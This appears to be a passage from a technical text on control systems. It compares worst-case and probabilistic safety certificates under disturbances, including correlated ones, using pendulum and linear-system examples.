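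If the larger shifts continue, the guarantee of reaching the goal can fail while the guarantee of avoiding unsafe states still holds. With shifts of up to 0.025 at every step, V for the same pendulum never exceeds 1.54, so the pendulum cannot reach an unsafe state. But an opponent can keep it out of the goal forever with shifts of only 0.01. An engineer who expects occasional strong disturbances could therefore certify two radii, a smaller one for the whole task and a larger one for avoidance alone.

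A worst-case guarantee holds even when disturbances are correlated over time, because it covers every sequence of shifts up to δ, including a steady wind. The supermartingales and the other probabilistic certificates assume that each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. In the example y′ = 0.9y + d, independent shifts cause a failure in fewer than one run in 20 million. If d instead has the same distribution but stays constant throughout each run, y approaches 10d, and the run fails whenever |d| is above 0.009. This happens in 10% of runs.

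A probabilistic certificate can include such a disturbance as a state variable, for example a wind speed that changes randomly from step to step. This adds a dimension and requires a model of the wind. Conformal bounds based on whole runs need no such model, because the steps within a run don't have to be independent as long as the runs are comparable. Simulations can likewise replay complete recorded sequences of disturbances instead of drawing a new shift at every step.
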